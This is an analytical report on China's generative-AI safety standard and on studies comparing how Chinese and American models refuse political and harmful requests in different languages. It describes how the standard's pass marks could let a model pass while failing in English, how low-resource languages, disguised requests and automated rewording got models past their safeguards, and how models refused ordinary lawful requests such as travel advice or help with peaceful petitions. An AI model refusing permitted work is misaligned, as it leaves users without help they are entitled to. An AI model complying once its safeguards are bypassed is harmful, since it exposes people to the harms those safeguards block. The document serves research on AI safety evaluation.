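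Coverage of other general harms is thin. None of the 31 risks mentions chemical, biological or cyber weapons. A tester could place a request for help with a chemical attack under terrorism or national security, but the developer doesn't have to write such a question. Under the general provisions of the 2024 document, as translated by AGORA, companies should pay attention to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, and be cautious about systems that might deceive people or copy themselves. The document set no question count or pass mark for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

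However, the regulator is concerned with more than what it requires developers to test. In its July 2026 account of the enforcement campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) praised MiniMax for detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. A company might reasonably conclude that the CAC would hold it responsible for such misuse, regardless of what the required tests cover.

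Self-harm falls under the risk of endangering someone's physical or mental health, in group A.4. The rules require only 20 questions on this risk in the output bank and none in the must-refuse bank. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, 20 of them on this risk, and a tester samples 1,000 in the same proportions. The sample would include ten questions on this risk, and a model that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point and could still pass easily.

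A developer could also decide that those 20 questions need not mention suicide. Colville, writing for the China Media Project, examined a set of sample questions that was sold in 2024 as a supplement to the standard and partly written by a key body in the drafting. None of the questions is about suicide, and he reported that most of those on physical and mental health were about stopping people from spreading false health information. He concluded that the government cared more about social instability than about any one person's health. The set is evidence of how people close to the drafting understood the risk, but developers write their own question banks, which may differ.

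The political questions in the sample set are much more specific. According to the China Media Project, they treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as examples of undermining national unity. Academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a risk to national security. A model trained on questions like these would learn to refuse far more than incitement.

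Colville used this material to argue against researchers who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety as converging. One of them, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed to a pledge that leading Chinese developers signed in December 2024 to test their models for safety. Colville replied that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard, so the standard is probably a fair guide to what they mean by safety. This is a good argument about what the companies agreed to test for the regulator, but it is weaker as evidence of their other work, and Colville accepts that each company has its own internal safety benchmarks.

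The gap on suicide narrowed for one kind of product on 15 July 2026, when China's rules on human-like AI services took effect. The rules ban content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, as 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. They also ban emotional manipulation and excessive flattery that harms users' real relationships, although the list again begins with subversion and separatism. Services must detect distress, intervene in a crisis and remind users to take a break after two hours, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A company must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes.

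The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft of these rules as a significant expansion from content control towards wider social harms. It also warned that much would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version applies to "sustained emotional interaction" and excludes customer service, office work, education and research. It might therefore not cover a single emotional conversation with a general chatbot.

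ByteDance and Alibaba responded to the rules before they took effect by moving to disable custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?*. This is consistent with effort following the regulator, though here the regulator was asking for protection from a general harm. Removing a feature in China does not help people who use the model elsewhere, as training it to handle suicidal users better would.

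### Whether the tests cover languages other than Chinese

The 2025 standard requires the output, must-refuse and must-answer banks to "fully cover each language supported by the service", not only Chinese.

The clause is new. The February 2024 technical document has the same bank sizes and pass marks, but it mentions languages only when it requires several sources of training data for each one. A developer could have met its testing requirements with Chinese questions alone. Many of the Chinese models that researchers have studied date from that period. Colville's comparison of chatbots in Chinese and English took place before November 2025, so it can't show whether the new clause has made a difference.

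The clause also doesn't explain what full coverage means. The minimum question counts apply to each risk across all languages combined, so a developer could write 49 questions about separatism in Chinese and one in English. The clause appears only in the appendix for reference, so a developer could treat it as optional. Most importantly, the standard has no separate pass mark for each language.

Suppose 15 of the 300 sampled must-refuse questions are in English and the other 285 are in Chinese. A model that refuses every Chinese question and answers every English one has a refusal rate of exactly 95%, so it passes. The over-refusal test has the same weakness. If 15 of the 300 must-answer questions are in English and the model refuses only those, its over-refusal rate is 5%, which is also a pass. A company could therefore meet the standard with a service that, in English, refuses nothing harmful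 or refuses everything harmless.

More generally, let *s* be the share of sampled must-refuse questions in English and *r* the model's refusal rate on them. If the model refuses every Chinese question, its overall score is 1 − *s*(1 − *r*). To reach 95%, it needs *s*(1 − *r*) to be no more than 0.05:

| Share of questions in English | Lowest English refusal rate that still passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
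| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% |

The standard lets the developer decide how to split its questions between Chinese and English. A company that split them evenly would have to make the model refuse reliably in both languages. If it wrote only a few English questions, it would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves in English, and the regulator would see the same passing score. Failures in Chinese leave room for fewer failures in English, so a developer with a mediocre Chinese score would have to take English more seriously.

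Averaging can also hide a failed subject. In a must-refuse bank of exactly 500 questions, the 20 on separatism make up 4%, so a model that answered all of them and refused everything else would score about 96%. A company would still be foolish to try this, because the CAC can demand corrections or suspend the service over individual answers. If Chinese models are especially strict about politics, that power is a more plausible explanation than the pass marks alone. Companies may expect the CAC to be more likely to punish a political answer in Chinese than a dangerous answer in English.

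The standard also doesn't require safety training in each language. It suggests training the model on labelled safety examples, but sets no minimum for English or any other language. The rules for labelling those examples "should" cover all 31 risks, which assessors treat as optional, although the 2024 document required it. The keyword library that companies use to screen questions and answers needs at least 10,000 terms on the 17 risks in the first two groups, but all of them could be in Chinese. A developer might therefore train and filter in Chinese and rely on refusals carrying over to English well enough to pass.

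Whether the standard requires testing in other languages depends largely on what counts as "supported". Large models can often answer in languages their developers never advertise. If a service lists only Chinese and English, its developer can meet the standard without testing the model in Hausa, even if it answers Hausa speakers every day.

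## Political refusals by Chinese models in Chinese and in English

A Chinese service can pass the national standard's tests while behaving very differently in Chinese and in English, so its score is a poor guide to its behavior in either language. To compare the two, researchers have given models the same political requests in both languages. If refusals depend on the language of a request, users can avoid most of them by switching to English, but if they depend on its subject, the restrictions also affect people who never write in Chinese.

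In most of these tests, the subject matters more than the language. Chinese models refuse far more requests about Chinese politics than American models do, and even in English they decline to help with political activity in China that they would help with in Canada. The effect of language is less consistent. Models, including American ones, usually refuse more factual questions in Chinese than in English.

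### Factual questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked models to describe people, events, laws and organisations, usually with the prompt "Please tell me about" followed by the subject. They took their 145 subjects from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each of nine models all the questions in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, so a full run produced 14,500 answers per model.

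When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Only DeepSeek and GPT-4o were 2025 models. The other seven date from 2023, so their results are out of date.

Pan and Xu found that models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was small compared with the difference between Chinese and American models. They plot the English refusal rates in a chart without printing the percentages, and they didn't test Ernie Bot in English.

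The wording of the questions may have narrowed the language gap. Pan and Xu wrote them in Chinese, and some of the English versions are blunter. The Chinese question about 1989 uses the neutral name "June Fourth incident", while the English one asks about the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". In English, the "three years of difficulty" become the Great Chinese Famine, and "internet commentators" become the 50 Cent Party, a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour. If blunt wording makes a model more likely to refuse, English looks more restricted in this test than it would if the questions were worded alike in both languages.

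The models most often refused questions on subjects that a Chinese censor would target. BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, then protests, religion and sovereignty. It rarely refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events. The other Chinese models followed a similar order.

Chinese and American models differed much less on the 30 less-sensitive questions, which still include political subjects such as Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu chose these questions by judgement, then confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them. Most of the subjects have an official account that a model can repeat, so the smaller gap shows that Chinese models will discuss them, but not that they do so freely.

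Counting only refusals also misses some of the political control. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these answers disputed the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Restrictions can also affect harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao were the reason.

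Their comparison of models released before and after China's 2023 rules is weak, because ChatGLM is the only Chinese model in the earlier group and the three later ones come from other developers. It would be much stronger if it compared models from the same developer before and after the rules.

### Whether switching to English helps

Other tests of factual questions disagree about the language effect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was similar to that of the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Frank's small test of GLM-Z1 also suggests less censorship in English, since the model answered every English question.

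*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports the opposite for three chatbots, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, which gave almost the same refusals and official positions in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The testers used just over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, so they had few prompts for each topic and language and could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also tested finished chatbots, where a filter in the service may block a topic in every language even if the underlying model would answer.

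In one case English was the more restricted language. For Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The answers in Chinese and Danish openly described how the government steers public opinion, while the English answer kept closer to the leadership's priorities. This was a single question, but the result makes sense, because a company trying to please the government might well train its model to defend China most carefully in the language foreigners use.

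### The same request, set in China and elsewhere

Chinese models might refuse more often than American ones just because they are more cautious, so Liu and colleagues compared each model's answers to different versions of the same request. In each request, an ordinary citizen wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and only the cities and the name of the government changed between versions. For example, a request for help organising a strike over the minimum wage was set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in two invented towns.

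The requests covered 18 policy topics. Half asked for help organising other people, for example through a petition or a boycott. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone. In each half, some requests supported the government's policy and others opposed it. This gave 216 political requests, 72 for each setting. The table shows the share that models openly refused in English:

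| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 |
| Average of the four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62 |
| Average of four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 23 |

The Chinese models refused 28.5% of the requests set in invented towns, close to their rate for foreign countries, so place names in general don't explain the jump in refusals. Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked to help with a petition in Canadian cities, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

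The group average hides large differences between models. ByteDance's Doubao refused most political requests, whichever country they were set in, while the other three models refused an average of about 12% of those set in foreign countries. DeepSeek's refusals depended most on the country. Two AI graders classified the answers, and human graders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77% for China and 22% for foreign countries.

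These English results differ greatly from CAISI's finding that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English. The tests used different versions of Kimi and also asked for different things. A model can describe a protest but refuse to help someone hold one. People writing in English may therefore meet few restrictions when they only want information, but many when they want help with activism about China.

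The timing could also matter. Pan and Xu ran their tests before the national standard began to call for test questions in every supported language, and Liu and colleagues ran theirs afterwards. Developers may have responded by making their models stricter in English, but the two studies' requests are too different for a comparison to show whether they did.

### Organising is more sensitive than criticism

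Liu and colleagues based their expectations on research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) had found that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action, whether the posts supported or opposed the government. A government can learn from criticism where it is unpopular, but an organised crowd can threaten it.

Across all three settings, Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise and 32.6% of requests to research or write alone. Organising mattered even when the citizen supported the government:

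| Position on the government's policy | Research or writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes it | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help organising apolitical events, such as a blood drive or a tree-planting day, raised refusals by only about eight points, so the models were reacting mainly to political organising. However, this comparison rests on just 12 apolitical requests and is no longer statistically significant when the test accounts for there being only four models.

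The pattern doesn't hold for every Chinese model. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao and 42 for Qwen, but DeepSeek refused solitary writing slightly more often than organising. If the developers were all implementing the same government priority, they did so in quite different ways.

All four models also refused far more than King, Pan and Roberts would predict. As a group, they refused 42% of requests to write criticism alone. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models could tell criticism from organising by asking them, in Chinese, to label each request. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. Yet the same three models refused about a fifth of the requests they had labelled as not mobilising when they received them in English. Doubao often refused even to label requests to organise in China. At least three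 of the models can tell criticism from organising, so their broad refusals are more likely to reflect how developers trained them or filtered their answers.

American models, which don't have approval from China's regulator, refused no requests set abroad but 22.9% of those set in China. Almost all of these refusals concerned organising. The published figures imply that American models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise opposition to the Chinese government in Chinese cities. The reason may be the risk that the user could be arrested for such a protest, or deference to Chinese law.

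The two groups therefore differ most clearly in solitary writing, which American models almost never refused in any setting. A general worry about the user's safety might explain why a model won't help plan a strike in Wuhan, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse an article supporting the government's pension plan.

### Fewer open refusals in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Organising still raised refusals by about 29 points, nearly the same as in English. But the gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad shrank from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese.

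This is partly because the models deflected more in Chinese, in 23% of political answers compared with about 2% in English. Deflections were more common when the request concerned China, so counting them as failures to help raises the gap in Chinese from 18 points to 32. That accounts for only about a third of the difference between the languages.

The coding rules affect how to read the 23%. Liu and colleagues counted replies that only sent the user to official channels as refusals, so most of the deflections were heavily qualified answers that still gave some of the help requested. A user in China might find such an answer partly useful, or might not notice that the model had left anything out.

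A smaller gap doesn't mean that Chinese models are more helpful in Chinese, since the gap could shrink because a model refuses fewer requests about China or more requests about France. Liu and colleagues report the Chinese results only as gaps, without the refusal rate for each setting, so it isn't clear which happened. A developer might well make a model more likely to refuse any request in Chinese about strikes, because the reader is probably in China even when the strike is in Lyon. The coding of the Chinese answers is also preliminary.

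They also tested how well refusals held up when someone reworded a refused request, which a high refusal rate does little to predict. On a separate set of requests about authoritarian abuses, an automated search got Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the requests they had refused in English and 65.9% of those they had refused in Chinese. American models were more resistant in both languages, complying with 40.7% in English and 52.1% in Chinese. Overall, each group's refusals held up better in its home language, but two Chinese models, Doubao and Kimi, were easier to get around in Chinese than in English.

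### Why the test for political refusals is inconclusive

Liu and colleagues also asked whether Chinese models are unusually strict about politics compared with other harmful subjects. This test used different requests. The political ones asked for help with authoritarian abuses such as rigging an election or suppressing opponents, and the others concerned harms such as hacking and harassment. The team matched 58 requests of each kind for severity and put them to the models in English:

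| Models | Political requests refused | Other harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100% |
| Four American models | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| Difference in points | 24.1 | 5.7 |

The Chinese models' lead was 18.4 points larger on political requests (24.1 − 5.7). The gap between settings in the Chinese-language experiment was also 18.4 points, by coincidence. With so few models, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The test that reassigned the country labels gives a p-value of 0.243, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

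The result also depends on two American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 20.7% of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60.3%. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 88.8%, the same as the Chinese models. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the result falls from 18.4 points to −0.9.

The non-political requests were also so easy that Chinese models refused all of them and American models nearly all, which left little room for the two groups to differ. If Chinese models are more cautious about everything, harder non-political requests might have shown a larger gap between the groups and reduced the 18.4 points.

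A high overall refusal rate on political requests is poor evidence of censorship, because most people would want a model to refuse to help rig an election, and some American models refuse this as reliably as Chinese ones. The experiment that changed the country avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself.

### One language in two scripts

If censored training text were enough to make a model refuse, models from outside China should also be more restricted in Chinese. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested this with two scripts. Writers in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, and those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script without changing its words or grammar, which avoids most of the translation problems of comparing Chinese with English.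 But a model receives different character codes for each script and will have learned them from different texts.

The team tested seven Western models from 2024, so the results apply to an earlier generation. The prompts covered 582 terms that had triggered censorship on the Chinese internet, 500 political prisoners, and 65 other sensitive subjects. A control set covered 491 ordinary nouns. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each script.

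The models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), the opposite of what one would expect from censored text. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more in Simplified. Sexual terms drew the most refusals, so many of the refusals had nothing to do with politics. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias. That is too broad, because censorship in mainland China gives no reason to expect more refusals in the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

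The answers the models did give fit the theory better. Asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, food and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it wrote of surveillance, camps and genocide. Answers in Simplified also scored as more neutral in automated scoring for six of the seven models, and the difference was statistically significant for four.

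The team also trained a classifier to distinguish censored from uncensored writing, using articles from Baidu's online encyclopedia as the censored examples and Chinese Wikipedia as the uncensored ones. It was right 91% of the time on news articles. According to the classifier, GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2 wrote more like censored sources in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional. But Llama showed a similar difference on the ordinary nouns, so its result may reflect style more than censorship. The classifier flagged the two Claude models' answers more often in Traditional, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

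The language of the question also affected refusals, which fell by about half in both scripts when the team asked in English and told the models to answer in Chinese. In most models, the answers in Simplified were still less opinionated than those in Traditional, so the script of the answer seems to influence what these models write even when the question is in English.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extended the comparison to a Chinese model. It put 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. The amount of bias varied with the language, but DeepSeek-R1 consistently produced much more state propaganda than the American model.

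### The "generalization failure" explanation

A pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, offered a different explanation for the language gap. *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes a test that the developer posted on X. The developer gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall.

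Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most of the requests in English but only about half in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also complied less often in Chinese. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, but the resulting model, R1 1776, still refused many of the requests in Chinese.

The developer called this a "generalization failure", made worse because so much political writing in Chinese is censored. A model generalises when it applies what it learned from some examples to new cases. If the developer is right, a model that learned from English examples to answer criticism of China fails to do so in Chinese, where it has seen less of such criticism. R1 1776 illustrates this well if Perplexity retrained it mainly in English, but TechCrunch doesn't report which languages the company used.

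The explanation is plausible, as several academics told TechCrunch, but the test can't establish it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests, and the developer who ran the test couldn't check the Chinese. Fifty requests are enough to detect a drop from nearly full compliance to half, but not a small difference. Qwen's results, at least, could also arise if its makers had deliberately trained it to be stricter in Chinese. Only the American models' results clearly need an explanation that doesn't involve China's regulator.

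*DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* reports that the developer later found R1-0528, an update of R1, to be the most censored DeepSeek model they had tested for criticism of the Chinese government. A change in post-training is a more likely cause than censored text, because the supply of Chinese text on the internet can't have changed much between the two versions.

### Russian models refuse most in Russian

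If home regulation or home-language text drives political refusals, the pattern should appear outside China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from five countries about 2,371 political figures. They asked each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. The models, which date from 2024, refused only 3.3% of the time overall, so the differences concern a small share of answers.

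The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and refused most about people born in Russia. A focus on domestic readers doesn't explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Both models sometimes gave identical replies to different questions. Noels and colleagues treat these stock replies as a sign of a filter around the model, which a company could apply to Russian without retraining the model.

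DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese political figures more often than questions about others, but they refused most often in Arabic rather than Chinese. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, which has to meet the same Chinese rules, refused few questions about Chinese figures but tended to omit information from its answers. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

Some of these refusals probably reflect ignorance. Noels and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal when a model claimed not to know the person, and a model may know fewer politicians in Arabic than in English. That could explain the high refusal rates in Arabic, but it is a poor explanation for the Russian models, which should know Russian politicians best in Russian.

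### Regulation or censored text

Censored training text and regulation should affect a model's answers differently. A model trained on little Chinese-language criticism of the Chinese government is likely to produce little of it, and may repeat the official account because its training text contained no other. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern in Western models. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to Beijing when they answered in Chinese.

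Missing training text is a weaker explanation for an open refusal, because models mostly learn to decline requests in post-training, or a filter declines for them. It is weaker still in English, where criticism of the Chinese government is plentiful, yet Chinese models refused 86.1% of English requests set in China. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could also explain how to organise a petition, and usually did when the petition was in another country.

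Regulation explains these refusals better. A company that needs the CAC's approval has a strong reason to stop its model from helping with political requests, and the subjects Chinese models refuse to discuss overlap with the first group of risks in the national standard. The models also refuse in English, as one would expect if developers tested in English too or if training in Chinese carried over.

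The evidence that China's regulator caused the 62-point gap remains circumstantial. American models also treat China as a special case, with a gap of 23 points, so regulation can't explain the whole difference. If Chinese models share the caution behind the American gap, about 39 points would come from causes specific to Chinese developers. Some of those causes may not be regulatory, because a company may also avoid politics to protect its business or copy other Chinese models. The differences between Doubao and DeepSeek, which face the same rules, show how much depends on each company.

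The two causes also overlap, since China's rules restrict the text that developers may train on. Researchers could still compare a model before and after its post-training. If the early version answers questions about Tiananmen in both languages and the released version refuses, missing training text can't be the reason. Comparing the service a company offers in China with the one it offers abroad would show whether its restrictions depend on the regulator's jurisdiction or the user's language.

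## Safeguards against general harms, language by language

Chinese models often withhold help with Chinese politics even from people who write in English. Their safeguards against general harms, such as fraud, violence and self-harm, could still vary by language. If developers focus on the languages that regulators test, Chinese models should be safest in Chinese. If developers focus on English and other languages with plentiful data, every model should be safest in English and least safe in languages with little text.

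Recent tests fit neither prediction well. Protection varies far more between companies than between languages, and the least protected language changes with the model and the wording of the requests. African languages appear poorly protected, but several of the tests are small, and some of the models have very limited ability in these languages.

### What the first studies found

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that harmful requests in low-resource languages could get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Researchers soon measured the problem more widely with two test sets. MultiJail contains 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, from English to Javanese, and XSafety contains about 28,000 prompts across ten languages. In tests with both sets, safeguards were weaker outside English, particularly in low-resource languages.

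Those results describe models that companies have since replaced. But they shaped what later researchers expected, and Zhang and colleagues reused both sets in 2026 to check whether that expectation still held.

### Models that fail most in English

Zhang's team tested 16 models from five companies. Most were the companies' cheaper, faster models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran each model at up to four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail request ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million responses.

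A raw harmful-response rate mixes several things together. A model might fail in Javanese because it is unsafe in general, because all models struggle with Javanese, or because the Javanese version of one request is unusually hard to recognise as harmful. To separate these, the team borrowed a method from exam design. Examiners estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time, so that a pupil who took a hard paper isn't marked down for it. Here the models are the pupils, the requests are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer. The chance of a safe response rises with the result of this subtraction:

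(the model's overall safety + its adjustment for the language) − (the request's difficulty + the language's difficulty + the extra difficulty of that request in that language)

If every model does worse on most requests in Javanese, the method attributes the failures to the language. If only one model does worse, the method adjusts its estimate of that model's safety in Javanese. If models fail on a single request in Javanese but handle it in English, the last term accounts for the difference. English is the reference, with all its language terms set to zero. The team also picked 40 requests with similar results across languages to keep the scale consistent, much as examiners reuse a few questions to compare exam results from different years.

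The raw rates and the method's estimates agree that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English:

| Company's models | Configurations | Harmful-response rate, all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The 22 configurations are not fully independent, because settings of the same model behave much alike. Counting one setting per model, six of the 16 models failed most in English. GPT models often followed the older pattern and failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

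DeepSeek's result gives little support to the regulator explanation because the difference between languages is tiny, even though the Chinese company's protection was weakest in the main language of its foreign users. A failure rate of 3% is about nine of the 315 requests in each language, so a handful of requests could decide which language comes last. The choice of grader also matters at this scale. When two other AI graders marked a sample of DeepSeek's answers, one lowered its failure rate from 2.8% to 2.0% and the other raised it to 3.6%. The four configurations are also a single model at four settings, so they are not four independent results.

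The regulator explanation also accounts for only part of the pattern. It explains why DeepSeek would be safer in Chinese than in English, but not why it would be safer in Swahili or Javanese, which the CAC is even less likely to check.

Grok shows the same pattern much more strongly. Its models answered 22.0% of the English requests harmfully, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was wider in versions that answer without reasoning first (35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali) than in the reasoning versions (10.0% and 6.8%). Chinese regulation can't explain this, because Grok's developer, xAI, is American. The pattern might arise if a company wanted its chatbot to be permissive and trained it mostly in English, but Zhang and colleagues have no evidence of the cause.

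The pattern may arise because the requests were written in English and work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English on XSafety. But XSafety's prompts are also translated from English, so this check doesn't rule it out. With XSafety, eight GPT configurations joined the list of those least safe in English and eight Grok configurations dropped off it, which suggests that the choice of requests affects which companies' models show the pattern.

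Bad translation is a poorer explanation, because errors that turn a harmful request into an innocent one make other languages look less safe than English, not safer. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, for example, a request about car theft became a question about warming up a car. Fewer than half of the models' answers counted as safe, presumably because the models answered what looked like an innocent question.

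Even models whose average safety looks good in low-resource languages seem to have gaps around particular requests. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, the team found that 44% of requests were still noticeably harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The hardest cases tended to involve physical matters such as theft and weapons, while safeguards against discrimination carried over better.

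### Companies differ more than countries

MultiJail's requests are translations, so they miss harms that depend on local institutions. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses new requests written for ten countries, in one main language per country. A South Korean request, for instance, might involve fraud against tenants in the *jeonse* system of lump-sum housing deposits. Two native speakers per country helped select the material. The 5,500 cases include 4,500 disguised harmful requests and 1,000 tests of cultural awareness. The team ran them on ten leading models and 27 local models built for particular countries or regions.

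The table gives harmful-response rates for five of the ten leading models, with the average for all ten:

| Model | US (English) | Indonesia | Spain | South Korea | UAE (Arabic) | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.1% | 10.4% | 19.6% | 29.1% | 40.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 29.1% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
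| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 42.0% | 50.2% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| Average of ten models | 34.5% | 38.7% | 48.3% | 52.8% | 57.0% | 44.8% |

The average rate differs by about 23 points between the safest and least safe countries, and by 96 points between the safest and least safe models. Someone writing in Arabic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better protected than someone writing in English to GPT-5.4. Since the companies that make these models sell largely in the same markets, much of the difference between models must come from the companies' decisions about safety.

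English had the lowest average, as the data explanation predicts, but the averages for the other languages don't follow the amount of training text available. Models did worse in Spain, Germany and France than in Indonesia and Türkiye, although Spanish, German and French all have more training text than Indonesian or Turkish.

Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the third-safest model, behind two Claude models, and it was safest in American English. This counts against the idea that Chinese companies neglect general harms outside their home market, but doesn't refute it, because the set has no requests in Chinese, where Qwen3.5 might do better still.

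Grok 4.20 reverses Zhang's result. It gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the American requests and 48.2% of the Spanish ones. xAI may have improved its English safeguards in this newer version. But the style of request also seems to matter. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, which covers six other models too, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that under one kind of attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Yet it is among the models that Zhang's team found least safe in English when the requests were undisguised. Its English safety training may have focused on recognising disguised requests and neglected plainly worded ones. Whatever the reason, a single test can't establish in which language a model is least safe.

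The country figures need some caution. Each country has its own requests, so the UAE's high rate could mean that its requests were harder. With one language per country, the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the requests. Choi and colleagues kept only disguises that had already worked on one of three other models, which may favour some of the tested models over others. One of the five subject groups is politics and misinformation, so the rates cover more than general harms. The AI grader's ratings matched those of human graders on 82.9% of a sample.

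The cultural cases are ordinary requests containing a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death. The leading models identified the problem in 49.9% of cases on average. When the team asked about the same sensitivities directly, recognition rose to 83.2%, so the models often failed to apply knowledge they had. The countries rank differently on these cases than on harmful requests. Türkiye was among the safer countries for harmful requests but had the second-lowest score for cultural awareness, at 38.5%. South Korea had the second-highest harmful-response rate but also the second-highest cultural score.

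### Models that look safe because they don't engage

Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. The ten leading models gave almost no such replies, so their low rates of harmful answers mostly reflect refusals. Among the 27 local models, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (correlation −0.81).

Part of that correlation is automatic, because a reply counted as irrelevant can't also be counted as harmful. The local models that appeared safest provide a more direct check. Seven gave harmful answers to fewer than 35% of requests, and four of those seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than real refusals. CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, had a harmful-response rate of only 8.0%, but it scored close to chance on a multilingual test of general knowledge. The team also had to discard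 100 of the model's 450 responses because of technical faults.

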